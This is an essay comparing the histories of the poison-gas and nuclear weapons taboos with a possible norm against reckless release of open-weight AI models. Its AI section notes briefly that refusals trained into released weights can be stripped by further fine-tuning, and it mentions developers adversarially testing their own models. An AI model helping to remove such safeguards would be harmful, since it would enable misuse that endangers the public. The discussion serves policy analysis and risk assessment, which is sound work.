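# Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons taboos as models for stigmatizing reckless AI release

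## What is a weapons taboo, and what would a taboo on reckless AI release forbid?

A weapons taboo is a shared conviction that no decent government uses a certain kind of weapon, however effective it might be in battle. Such taboos cover nuclear weapons, poison gas, and biological weapons, which spread disease or toxins made by living things. These taboos were not inevitable. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald (2005) set out to explain why Radford was wrong.

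AI developers decide how widely to share the models they build, and some models can help a person who wants to cause mass harm as readily as they help a researcher. A developer who carelessly shares such a model might one day be disgraced as a government that gasses a town is now. Whether that could happen depends on what a taboo is and what a taboo on reckless release would forbid.

### Norms, stigma and taboos

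A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for a given kind of actor. Surgeons, soldiers and states answer to different standards. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, look for the disapproval that follows when an actor breaks one and for the excuses the actor offers. In the 1990s, for example, the United States made an effort to explain why it needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against them.

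Stigma is discredit attached to an object, an act or the people who commit it. Governments have sometimes written it into law. In the opening lines of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty against gas and germ warfare, the signatories call the use of gas "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" (text from the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925)). By that wording, a government that uses gas is outside the civilized world.

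A taboo is an unusually strong norm. In Tannenwald's account, it prohibits something people see as dangerous, and they expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also has a bright line, a limit so clear that everyone can tell whether somebody has crossed it. Over time people come to take the taboo for granted, until officials hardly think of the forbidden act as an option. The nuclear line runs between any nuclear weapon and none at all, so a small battlefield warhead counts the same as a bomb that destroys a city. This line is a convention, and Tannenwald stresses that people had to draw it and then defend it each time engineers came up with a smaller bomb.

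She also distinguishes the taboo, a belief that nuclear weapons ought not to be used, from the fact that no government has used one in war since 1945. Either can exist without the other. A government may refrain from using nuclear weapons only because it fears retaliation, without any moral objection to using them. Political and military leaders already spoke of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. A long period of non-use therefore proves little by itself. Tannenwald looks for evidence of the belief in how leaders and the public talk about the weapons, in treaties that restrict them, and in military policies that reduce their role.

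### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the spread of a norm into three stages, and they argue that different people with different motives drive each one.

In the stage Finnemore and Sikkink call emergence, people or groups known as norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. The battle of Solferino in 1859 changed Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, who helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded in war. Commanders then treated captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant had to overturn an existing norm to establish his own. Finnemore and Sikkink think self-interest is a poor explanation for people like him, and point instead to empathy, altruism and belief in an idea. They also note that such people rarely succeed without an organization behind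 them.

A norm spreads through persuasion until it reaches a tipping point, which seldom comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Adoption then speeds up, as it did with women's suffrage. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban mattered more than the support of a country that had never made or laid one.

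In the cascade that follows the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even where nobody at home is asking for it. Other governments praise those that join and censure those that hold out, sometimes backing their words with aid or sanctions, while campaigners publicize violations. Leaders give way because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong, and to think well of themselves. Eventually the norm is internalized and people stop arguing about it, just as few people today debate whether slavery is useful. Habit does much to sustain the norm at this stage, and so does professional training, since people who study medicine or law learn what to value along with how to do the job.

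Many norms never get that far. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign failed. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens, but they can say which norms are more likely to succeed. Clear and specific rules do better than vague ones. Rules against bodily harm to innocent people also do well, especially when few steps separate the act from the injury. A new rule also benefits from resembling an older one. The ban on gas, for example, drew strength from an older ban on poison.

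Weapons taboos seem to depend less on great-power support than one might expect. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, and the political scientist Petrova argues that such opposition can be part of why a norm spreads. Tannenwald gives protesters and states without nuclear weapons much of the credit for the nuclear taboo, which developed despite steady resistance from the US government.

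### What it means to release an AI model

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Training, the process of finding good weights, is the expensive part and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps a model's weights on machines it controls, and people use the model through a chat window or send requests to it from their own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places hosted access towards the closed end of a scale from closed to open release. Open-weight release is further towards the open end, because the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers withhold the training data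 and the code that produced them.

In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and checks for problems before each expansion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese company Z.AI co-wrote, reports that the company released its GLM-5.3 model this way. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

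These forms of release differ most in what the developer can do afterwards. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close an abuser's account, fix a flaw for every user at once, or shut the model down. It can do none of this to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Websites that carry the weights can take them down, which deters people who are only curious, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but can't reverse that release.

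Safeguards also weaken when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs to screen what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals without the screening programs. Because the refusals are stored in the weights, that person can change them, and a modest amount of further training is often enough. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, and the largest models need expensive hardware. But Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for everyone else.

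A developer can make protection more durable by removing hazardous information from the data before training, because later tampering cannot easily bring out knowledge the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information from another source.

But open weights also do a great deal of good. Researchers without large budgets can study the models' internals. Speakers of small languages can adapt the models, and anyone with sensitive records can run one without sending those records to an outside company. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that keeps its own models closed. During an industry dispute over open weights in July 2026, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

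### What "reckless release" would and would not condemn

Recklessness is therefore a better target for a taboo than openness itself. Reckless release here means making a model widely available without testing it for dangerous capabilities, or without adequate safeguards after finding them. A dangerous capability is one that would substantially help someone cause mass harm, such as through a biological attack or a large cyberattack.

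Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, publish the weights of new models in the same week. Alder first spends a month trying to make its model dangerous. Its testers remove the refusals, train the model further on biology and hacking, and find that it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer. Alder publishes these findings with the weights. Birch's testers find that their model can coach a novice through work that used to require a trained virologist. Birch publishes anyway because a rival is about to, and it relies on refusals to prevent misuse, even though its own staff removed them in an afternoon.

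The two releases are equally open and permanent, but only Birch's is reckless. Birch might have behaved responsibly with the same model if it had kept the weights on its own machines, admitted only vetted users and screened their requests. If Alder had skipped its month of tests, it would deserve blame for the gamble even if the model later proved harmless. A company that never publishes weights can also be reckless, by opening an untested model to millions of subscribers.

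Alder partly resembles a real case. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes as a test. It reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

A rule of this kind can sound much like a taboo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report in favour of tiered release, ends with the sentence "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." But "safely" requires a judgment, as do "adequate" and "substantial" in the working definition. Of Tannenwald's marks, reckless release fits the bright line worst. Everyone can see whether a company has published a set of weights, but deciding whether it did so recklessly means judging test results, usually by asking how much the model adds to the risk from tools that people already have. Specialists call this marginal risk, and the *International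 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can together produce a large increase in danger.

### Developing, possessing, releasing, using

A taboo can forbid developing something, possessing it, releasing it to others, or using it. The weapons taboos began by forbidding use. Under the Geneva Protocol, governments gave up gas and germs as methods of war, but Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that they could still acquire and stockpile both. He still credits the Protocol with preparing the way for the total bans that came decades later, because it had already made using these weapons illegitimate.

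The Biological Weapons Convention, a total ban that opened for signature in 1972, forbids governments to develop, produce, stockpile, keep or transfer biological weapons. It has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in the 1990s. Its first article, reproduced in *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, forbids the same acts for chemical weapons, including transfer "to anyone", and also forbids their use.

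Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the taboo that Tannenwald describes covers only their use, and strictly speaking only their first use. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but it lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep theirs until some future disarmament. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons removes that exemption on paper. Its first article, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bans developing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

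By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining the newer treaty, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). That is more than half the world's states and well above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states, which are the critical ones for this norm, is among them.

| Act | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI models, under a taboo on reckless release |
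|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Treaty ban | Treaty ban | Ban for most states; five exempt | Not covered |
| Possessing | Treaty ban | Treaty ban | Ban for most states; five exempt | Not covered |
| Releasing or transferring | Treaty ban | Treaty ban | Treaty ban | Covered, if reckless |
| Using | Treaty ban | Treaty ban | Taboo on first use; only the 2017 treaty bans all use | Not covered |

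A taboo on reckless release would still allow a company to build and keep a dangerous model. The closest precedent is a lesser-known provision of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons but forbids them to transfer those weapons to anyone. The comparison is loose, because a government that gives away a bomb knows who received it and has one fewer, while a company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone at once and keeps its own copy. Someone else must also decide to attack before any harm occurs, so the causal chain is longer than in the cases Finnemore and Sikkink found easiest to condemn.

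## How did poison gas become a forbidden weapon?

Governments first banned gas as a weapon of war in 1899, when no army had any. Armies used it heavily from 1915 to 1918, and governments then banned it again. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), by the political scientist Richard Price, is the best-known account of how the ban took hold. A genealogy, in the sense Price takes from Nietzsche, traces a moral rule back through the accidents and quarrels that produced it, without assuming that anyone designed the rule for the purpose it serves today.

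Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, finds three simpler explanations for the gas taboo incomplete: that people have an inborn horror of poison, that armies found gas useless, and that each side feared the other's gas. Soldiers of the First World War disagreed about whether gas was worse than shellfire, and the men in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks more. Generals disagreed about whether gas was useful. During the Second World War, the American brigadier general Alden Waitt called it "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese troops dug into caves. Fear of retaliation may have restrained Hitler, but it cannot explain the many wars in which a government with gas did not use it against an enemy that had none.

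### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments renounced shells whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Nobody had yet developed such a shell, which Price thinks is a large part of why the ban passed. The delegates wanted agreements to show for a grand conference, and they lost nothing by giving up a weapon they did not have.

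The 1899 declaration on gas shells came out of a subcommittee on explosives. The much older rule against poison went into a separate article, which passed without any real discussion. The delegates do not seem to have thought of a gas shell as another kind of poison, though Finnemore and Sikkink may be right that the old rule strengthened the new one.

The United States refused to join the ban. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval officer in its delegation, argued that a new weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The weapon did not exist yet, but refusing to give it up already carried some stigma. Price found that one of the Americans had noticed "a certain disposition" at the conference "to attach odium" to their position.

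The promise had large gaps. It bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined either side. It also covered only projectiles.

### Gas on the Western Front

In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. Hansard (1915), the record of the British parliament, shows that a member named Denman asked a few weeks later whether any treaty forbade gas that did not come out of a shell. The minister, Tennant, conceded that the Hague Declaration named only projectiles, which did not include cylinders, but he thought it obvious that the Declaration was meant to stop the gas and not a particular way of spreading it.

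The Germans also made the bolder argument that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to bits with artillery, which, if true, meant the Hague ban had no point.

The Allies retaliated with gas, but at first they escalated gradually. British and French commanders initially refused to fire shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid. The French allowed phosgene at the end of February 1916, when their position at Verdun looked critical, and first used prussic acid on the Somme that July. In 1919 the director of the French chemical services explained that his side had held these shells back until the Germans fired shells that were about as toxic. Price advises caution with such postwar accounts, and this one is plainly convenient for its author, but a French official still thought it worth showing that the enemy had gone first.

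Soldiers meanwhile got masks and became used to gas. Many grudgingly came to accept it as an unavoidable part of modern war. Most new weapons gain acceptance this way, and in 1918 there was little reason to expect gas to be an exception.

### How the gas lobby helped to outlaw gas

After the First World War, two groups in the United States and Britain had reason to keep the public afraid of gas. Chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the officers who ran chemical warfare departments wanted their departments to survive in peacetime. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) describes a massive campaign of exaggeration on behalf of both groups. In March 1921 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched, a story based on reports spread by the US Chemical Warfare Service.

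Gas was easier to defend against than any other new offensive weapon of the period. The lobby's opponents would ordinarily have pointed this out, but they were campaigning against gas warfare and told the same frightening stories to build opposition to it. The lobby wanted voters to conclude that the country needed its own gas. Many concluded instead that governments should abolish it. Norm entrepreneurs usually have to struggle for attention, but the lobby's spending on publicity helped these campaigners get it.

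The lobby began to play down the danger of gas once it saw the effect of public fear. By 1926 members of the Chemical Warfare Service were giving newspapers much milder assessments, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, had conflicting advice about gas. An American advisory committee that included General John Pershing, who had commanded the US army in France, wanted it outlawed. A subcommittee of experts and General Amos Fries of the Chemical Warfare Service wanted governments to treat gas like high explosives, forbidding its use against cities and other large groups of noncombatants but allowing it against soldiers. Hughes proposed an absolute prohibition. He was ready to fall back on the experts' rule if he met stiff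 opposition, but the other delegations accepted his text as Article V of the Washington treaty.

The delegates accepted the gas ban in the 1922 Washington treaty for much the same reason as the delegates of 1899 had accepted theirs, because it seemed neither new nor important. The Hague Declaration had already banned gas shells, and the Versailles Treaty had recently barred Germany from having gas. The new clause also wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The US Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, an online history. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its terms on submarines.

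At a conference on the arms trade in 1925, the US government tried again to get a ban, and the delegates based the Geneva Protocol on the Washington clause. The Protocol's preamble, which *The Geneva Protocol* reprints, presents the ban as already declared in treaties among most of the world's powers. These treaties were poor precedents because the war had discredited the Hague Declaration, the victors had dictated the Versailles Treaty, and the Washington clause was not in force.

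Price and Tannenwald conclude that a tradition of banning gas had become its own justification. They think governments probably would not have agreed on any ban between the wars without the 1899 text to reaffirm. This can't be tested, and a public so frightened of gas might have won a ban some other way. But the documents support their view, because each relies on the one before, and the delegates at Washington assumed the clause was an old rule.

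The Protocol was weaker than it looked. Most governments that joined it attached a reservation freeing them to retaliate against a state that broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States, which had proposed the ban twice, did not join until 1975. *U.S. Ratification Failure* describes how Fries, the chemical companies, veterans' groups and even the chemists' professional society lobbied Congress against the Protocol.

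### The argument that gas was humane

Besides lobbying, opponents of ratification argued that gas was kinder than high explosive, and they had casualty figures to support this. The British army listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed and no more than 6,062 of those, or about 3.3 percent, as killed. A 1935 American article claimed that 24 percent of US soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel had died, against 2 percent of those wounded by gas. The American Legion, which spoke for veterans, declared in 1926 that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". B. H. Liddell Hart, a British strategist whom the Germans had gassed in the First World War, recommended using gas in future wars.

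During the ratification debate, Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would stop the United States from using gas on "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". American soldiers, he said, would have to shoot, stab and shell these people "instead of blinding them for an hour or so until we could disarm them".

Defenders of gas called it humane because it had a lower death rate than other weapons. The comparison was reasonable, though masks had helped keep the gas figure low and a death rate leaves out what survivors went through. Critics seldom answered this argument. Price finds that they described gas injuries at length but rarely compared them with shell injuries. The argument was never settled, but governments eventually stopped making it. Italy used gas in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s, and neither defended itself by calling gas humane.

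The law accounts for part of the change. After 1925, a general who proposed using gas had to explain why his country should break a treaty, which he could not justify with casualty figures. Price gives at least as much weight to disuse. Civilians grew used to bombing as a normal part of war, but few ever encountered gas, so it never lost the strangeness of a new weapon. The restraint shown in the Second World War then became an argument against using gas. When US senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks decades later, one remark was that even Hitler had not used such weapons. Price observes that it did not matter that nobody in the room knew why he had not.

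Price doubts that gas is a worse way to die than the alternatives. When he wrote his genealogy, people in developing countries had said the same in private, but he knew of no government that would say so officially.

### Who counted as civilized

Reed's phrase "savage race" reflected a wider way of thinking. The European governments that began to regulate warfare in the nineteenth century saw themselves as a society of civilized states, and joining in the regulation was one way for a country to qualify as a member. The Hague promise protected only other members. Price and Tannenwald argue that this made gas harder to use between industrialized countries, because a government that used it risked its own standing. The same idea served as an excuse for using gas elsewhere.

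Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, on the excuse that Ethiopia had shown it was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Some observers took the attacks as proof that gas would be routine in the next European war. Others disagreed, and US military planners denied that they could learn anything from the gassing of an unprepared enemy in a colonial war.

Two other conflicts of the 1930s show how much the protection depended on where the war was fought. Foreign governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. In Spain in 1936, there were reports of tear gas on the government side, and the rebels said they had gas too but would "refuse to break the international law which forbids its use". That was enough for Britain to send diplomats to investigate and to warn both sides of grave consequences.

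Half a century later, Iraq made the same excuse on its own behalf. Defending his country's use of gas in July 1988, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz said, "You are living on a civilized continent."

### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran, and in 1988 it gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. It did not admit using chemical weapons until that year, the last of the war. Even then, its leaders professed support for the general rule against them and claimed only a right to defend their territory.

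Other governments did very little, and the Reagan administration largely played the attacks down. In a 2013 political science blog post, Price sees this as the old pattern, in which governments avoided using gas themselves but quietly tolerated its use outside the industrialized world.

The response that mattered was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators finished in 1992, after the war. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997. Outrage over Halabja, which a 2018 article in The Conversation credits for the treaty, can be only part of the explanation, since diplomats had already been working on a convention for years and the end of the Cold War made agreement much easier. Under the treaty, governments could no longer keep gas in reserve for retaliation, and they accepted inspections by a new body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition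 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Several Arab governments objected, asking why they should give up gas, by then nicknamed "the poor man's atomic bomb", while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald see even this as a sign of the taboo's strength, because the governments defended owning chemical weapons as a deterrent and complained about other countries' weapons, but did not defend using gas.

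### Syria

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people, by the count Price uses. More than 100,000 had already died in Syria's civil war without prompting any outside government to intervene. After the gas attack, President Barack Obama threatened to strike Syria. "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line," he said. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical arsenal, and the UN Security Council endorsed the plan.

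Price argued that autumn that the attack had left the taboo stronger. He relied on an idea from the scholars Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, that a norm can remain valid after somebody breaks it, depending on what the violator says and how others react. Both sides in Syria denied using gas. Only six states remained outside the Convention, and no other government looked ready to copy the attack. Price contrasted this with torture, where he suspected the Bush administration had done more lasting damage, because many other governments might well follow its example.

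Some critics thought the world had its priorities wrong. The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why governments were protecting the norm against gas when other weapons were killing far more civilians, and she worried that outrage over gas might make conventional slaughter easier to tolerate. Price admits that the taboo has always worked partly by making other weapons look normal, but he replies that nobody was about to intervene over the conventional killing anyway, so concern about gas had not displaced any such effort.

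Later events weakened Price's argument, because chemical attacks continued for years alongside the denials he took for a healthy sign. In the spring of 2018, more than four years after joining the Convention, the Syrian government carried out another chemical attack. The article in The Conversation, written in response, warned that the stigma might start to fade if such attacks became an ordinary feature of war. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but the OPCW is still issuing the monthly reports it began in 2013, including *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

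### Tear gas in Ukraine

The accusations against Russia mostly concern CS, a milder chemical. The Convention allows police forces to use this tear gas against crowds, but the OPCW counts it as a chemical weapon "if used as a method of warfare", the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russian drones drop gas munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters, presumably so that other weapons can reach them. Senator Reed had instead imagined gas as a way to take prisoners.

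OPCW teams have gone to Ukraine and confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, three times. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The second report, in February 2025, covered three more incidents. That June the organization found CS in seven more samples. The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* reports that they included soil and plants as well as a pair of grenade shells and what was left of a drone. The OPCW has not said who used the gas. FDD's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Russia's Likely Use of Chemical Weapons Against Ukraine* (2024) notes this about the first report, and the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes it about the second.

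In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and the United States imposed sanctions soon afterwards. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation blaming Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the investigation, while Russia's envoy called part of the evidence a fabrication.

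Moscow denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. It has asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia to investigate, as the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported in *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况*. The request cites Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) of the Convention, the provision Ukraine had used for its own requests.

By Price's standard, this norm is working, since the accused government claims to defend it. But a government can easily deny using chemical weapons to avoid sanctions while its soldiers keep using them, and the soldiers may not share its embarrassment. In May 2023, a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian troops, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

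But denial is a change from earlier practice. The United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam and defended this openly, arguing that neither counted as chemical warfare. Russia could try a similar defense of CS, but has instead said that the OPCW's reports have no real basis. The taboo has therefore tightened since the 1960s in what governments feel able to say, even about the mildest chemical agents.

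Whether the taboo still restrains states depends on the penalty. On this point Price is closer to the pessimists than his remarks on denial suggest. He wrote in 2013 that someone must uphold a norm when others violate it, "lest the violations become routine". Syria gave up its declared arsenal under threat of American missiles. Russia has faced sanctions and some humiliation at the OPCW. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, taking 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, as the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026) reported in *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*.

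That has not stopped the attacks, if Ukraine's records are right. In 2025 Ukraine reported that Russian forces had used hazardous chemical munitions almost 11,000 times since the full-scale invasion began, and that 2,862 soldiers had sought medical care. By March 2026 its count of uses had passed 12,500.

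## How did nuclear weapons come to be seen as unusable?

In 1945 few Americans saw anything shameful in the atomic bomb. Tannenwald reports that about 86 percent of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the only early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some atomic scientists. American leaders mostly saw the attacks as a continuation of their bombing of cities. Their firebombs had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo that March, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima.

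President Harry Truman at first presented the bomb as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. Two months later, he told Congress that it had saved American lives, and that argument became the standard defense.

Many military officers expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary equipment. As late as 1958, Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, predicted that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. By then a taboo on using them was already forming. Tannenwald, who concentrates on the United States, attributes the taboo to pressure from campaigners and the public, governments' use of moral arguments against a rival's weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use, which people slowly came to treat as an obligation.

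### Truman and the comparison with poison gas

The Second World War left two precedents for the bomb. The United States had used it with apparent success, and the air force planned to drop it on enemy cities in any future war. But armies had fought the whole war without using poison gas on European battlefields, though they had relied on it a generation earlier. Some Manhattan Project scientists had already compared the bomb to gas in the Franck report of June 1945.

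American officials began to worry that the bomb would be compared to poison gas once reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas as inhumane in 1943, so a bomb that poisoned its victims was an embarrassment. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former War Department aide, wrote that the bomb was meant to explode high in the air so that nobody could accuse the United States of using poison. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this is probably untrue, because officials had given little thought to radioactivity before Hiroshima and chose the height for the damage the blast would do. Bundy's account is better evidence of what worried officials after the bombing.

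Truman saw the bomb as different from ordinary weapons. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the damage and ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people" was too horrible. In 1946 he took the bombs away from the armed forces and put them under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with the president alone able to order their use. He defended that decision by saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed "women and children and unarmed people".

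Truman also began an enormous nuclear buildup and made the bomb central to American strategy, so his legacy is mixed. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, gives him less credit than Tannenwald does. She writes that the weapons stayed physically in military hands, and that President Dwight Eisenhower later let commanders use them in an emergency if they could not reach him. Her description fits Truman's first years less well than it fits the 1950s, when the United States moved large numbers of small nuclear weapons to Europe. Tannenwald thinks early civilian control taught officials to regard the bomb as different from other weapons. She suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed very differently or not at all.

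### Weapons of mass destruction

Campaigners who want to stigmatize a weapon first need people to see it as different from similar weapons. In 1945, anyone who condemned the atomic bombing of Hiroshima had to explain what made it worse than the firebombing of Tokyo.

In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed the American government's wartime scientific research, drafted part of a joint statement by the United States, Britain and Canada. It called for governments to give up atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Bush later recalled that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons. The United Nations General Assembly repeated his wording in January 1946, in its first resolution, which set up a commission to work towards nuclear disarmament.

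In August 1948 another UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects.

The UN definition put the bomb in the same class as gas and germs, which governments had already condemned. It classed existing weapons by type and set no minimum number of deaths, so it covered a nuclear shell fired at a column of tanks but not the firebombs dropped on Tokyo. A test based on deaths would have covered the firebombing and might have excluded the shell. The definition is hard to defend as a measure of suffering, but it gave the taboo a clear line. An American had named the category, but in the following decade American officials argued that small nuclear weapons did not belong in it.

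The UN also gave opponents of the bomb a permanent place to object to it. Both superpowers were building arsenals and had little intention of disarming, but they felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to keep up appearances, and each round gave their critics another chance to object. After 1961, countries outside both Cold War alliances, which had become a majority in the General Assembly, passed resolutions that called nuclear use a crime against humanity. The nuclear powers voted against these resolutions and then had to explain why.

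### Soviet proposals and the Stockholm petition

The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, while it built its own. A ban would have favored the Soviet Union, because its army was larger than the Western armies facing it in Europe and the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Most Western governments refused to consider a ban without verified disarmament.

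The most successful Soviet effort was the Stockholm petition of 1950, in which the communist-led World Peace Council called for a ban on nuclear weapons. It quickly collected a reported 500 million signatures. Many came from communist countries, where refusing to sign was risky, so the total is a poor measure of world opinion. China's leaders also promoted the petition, hoping it would discourage the United States from using the bomb in Korea.

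Skeptics conclude from this history that one great power simply created the taboo to use against another. Tannenwald partly agrees, since Soviet propaganda did make people afraid of nuclear war. But the United States first responded by defending nuclear weapons more loudly. She thinks it could have dismissed the Soviet proposals as propaganda if Western activists and developing countries had not been asking for much the same thing. The gas lobby of the 1920s had also spread a stigma for selfish reasons, and in both cases the message persisted after its sponsors' motives were gone.

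### The campaign against fallout

In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb. Elsewhere the public was mostly quiet until governments began testing hydrogen bombs, which are many times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. American and Soviet tests in 1954 and 1955 caused particular alarm. Nuclear tests spread radioactive dust around the world, and by July 1953 scientists had already detected strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. This gave even people who had never expected to be bombed reason to worry about what their children drank.

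The protests that followed were largest in North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States held marches and bought newspaper advertisements. Other protesters sailed into test zones and got a lot of press coverage. In a 1957 radio broadcast, Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, called for an end to testing and warned that more radioactivity would be a catastrophe for humanity.

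Campaigners and scientists taught the public to think of the bomb as a source of slow, invisible poisoning as well as a very large explosive. Groves had tried to prevent this association with gas. Western governments kept peace groups under surveillance and tried to disrupt their meetings. They also withheld information about radiation and issued reassurances that they sometimes knew were false. This secrecy made the campaigners more important, because the public had few other ways to learn about the danger.

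By the mid-1950s, American polls had begun to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders took that view. Later survey experiments suggest that people may drop this opposition when they consider a specific war.

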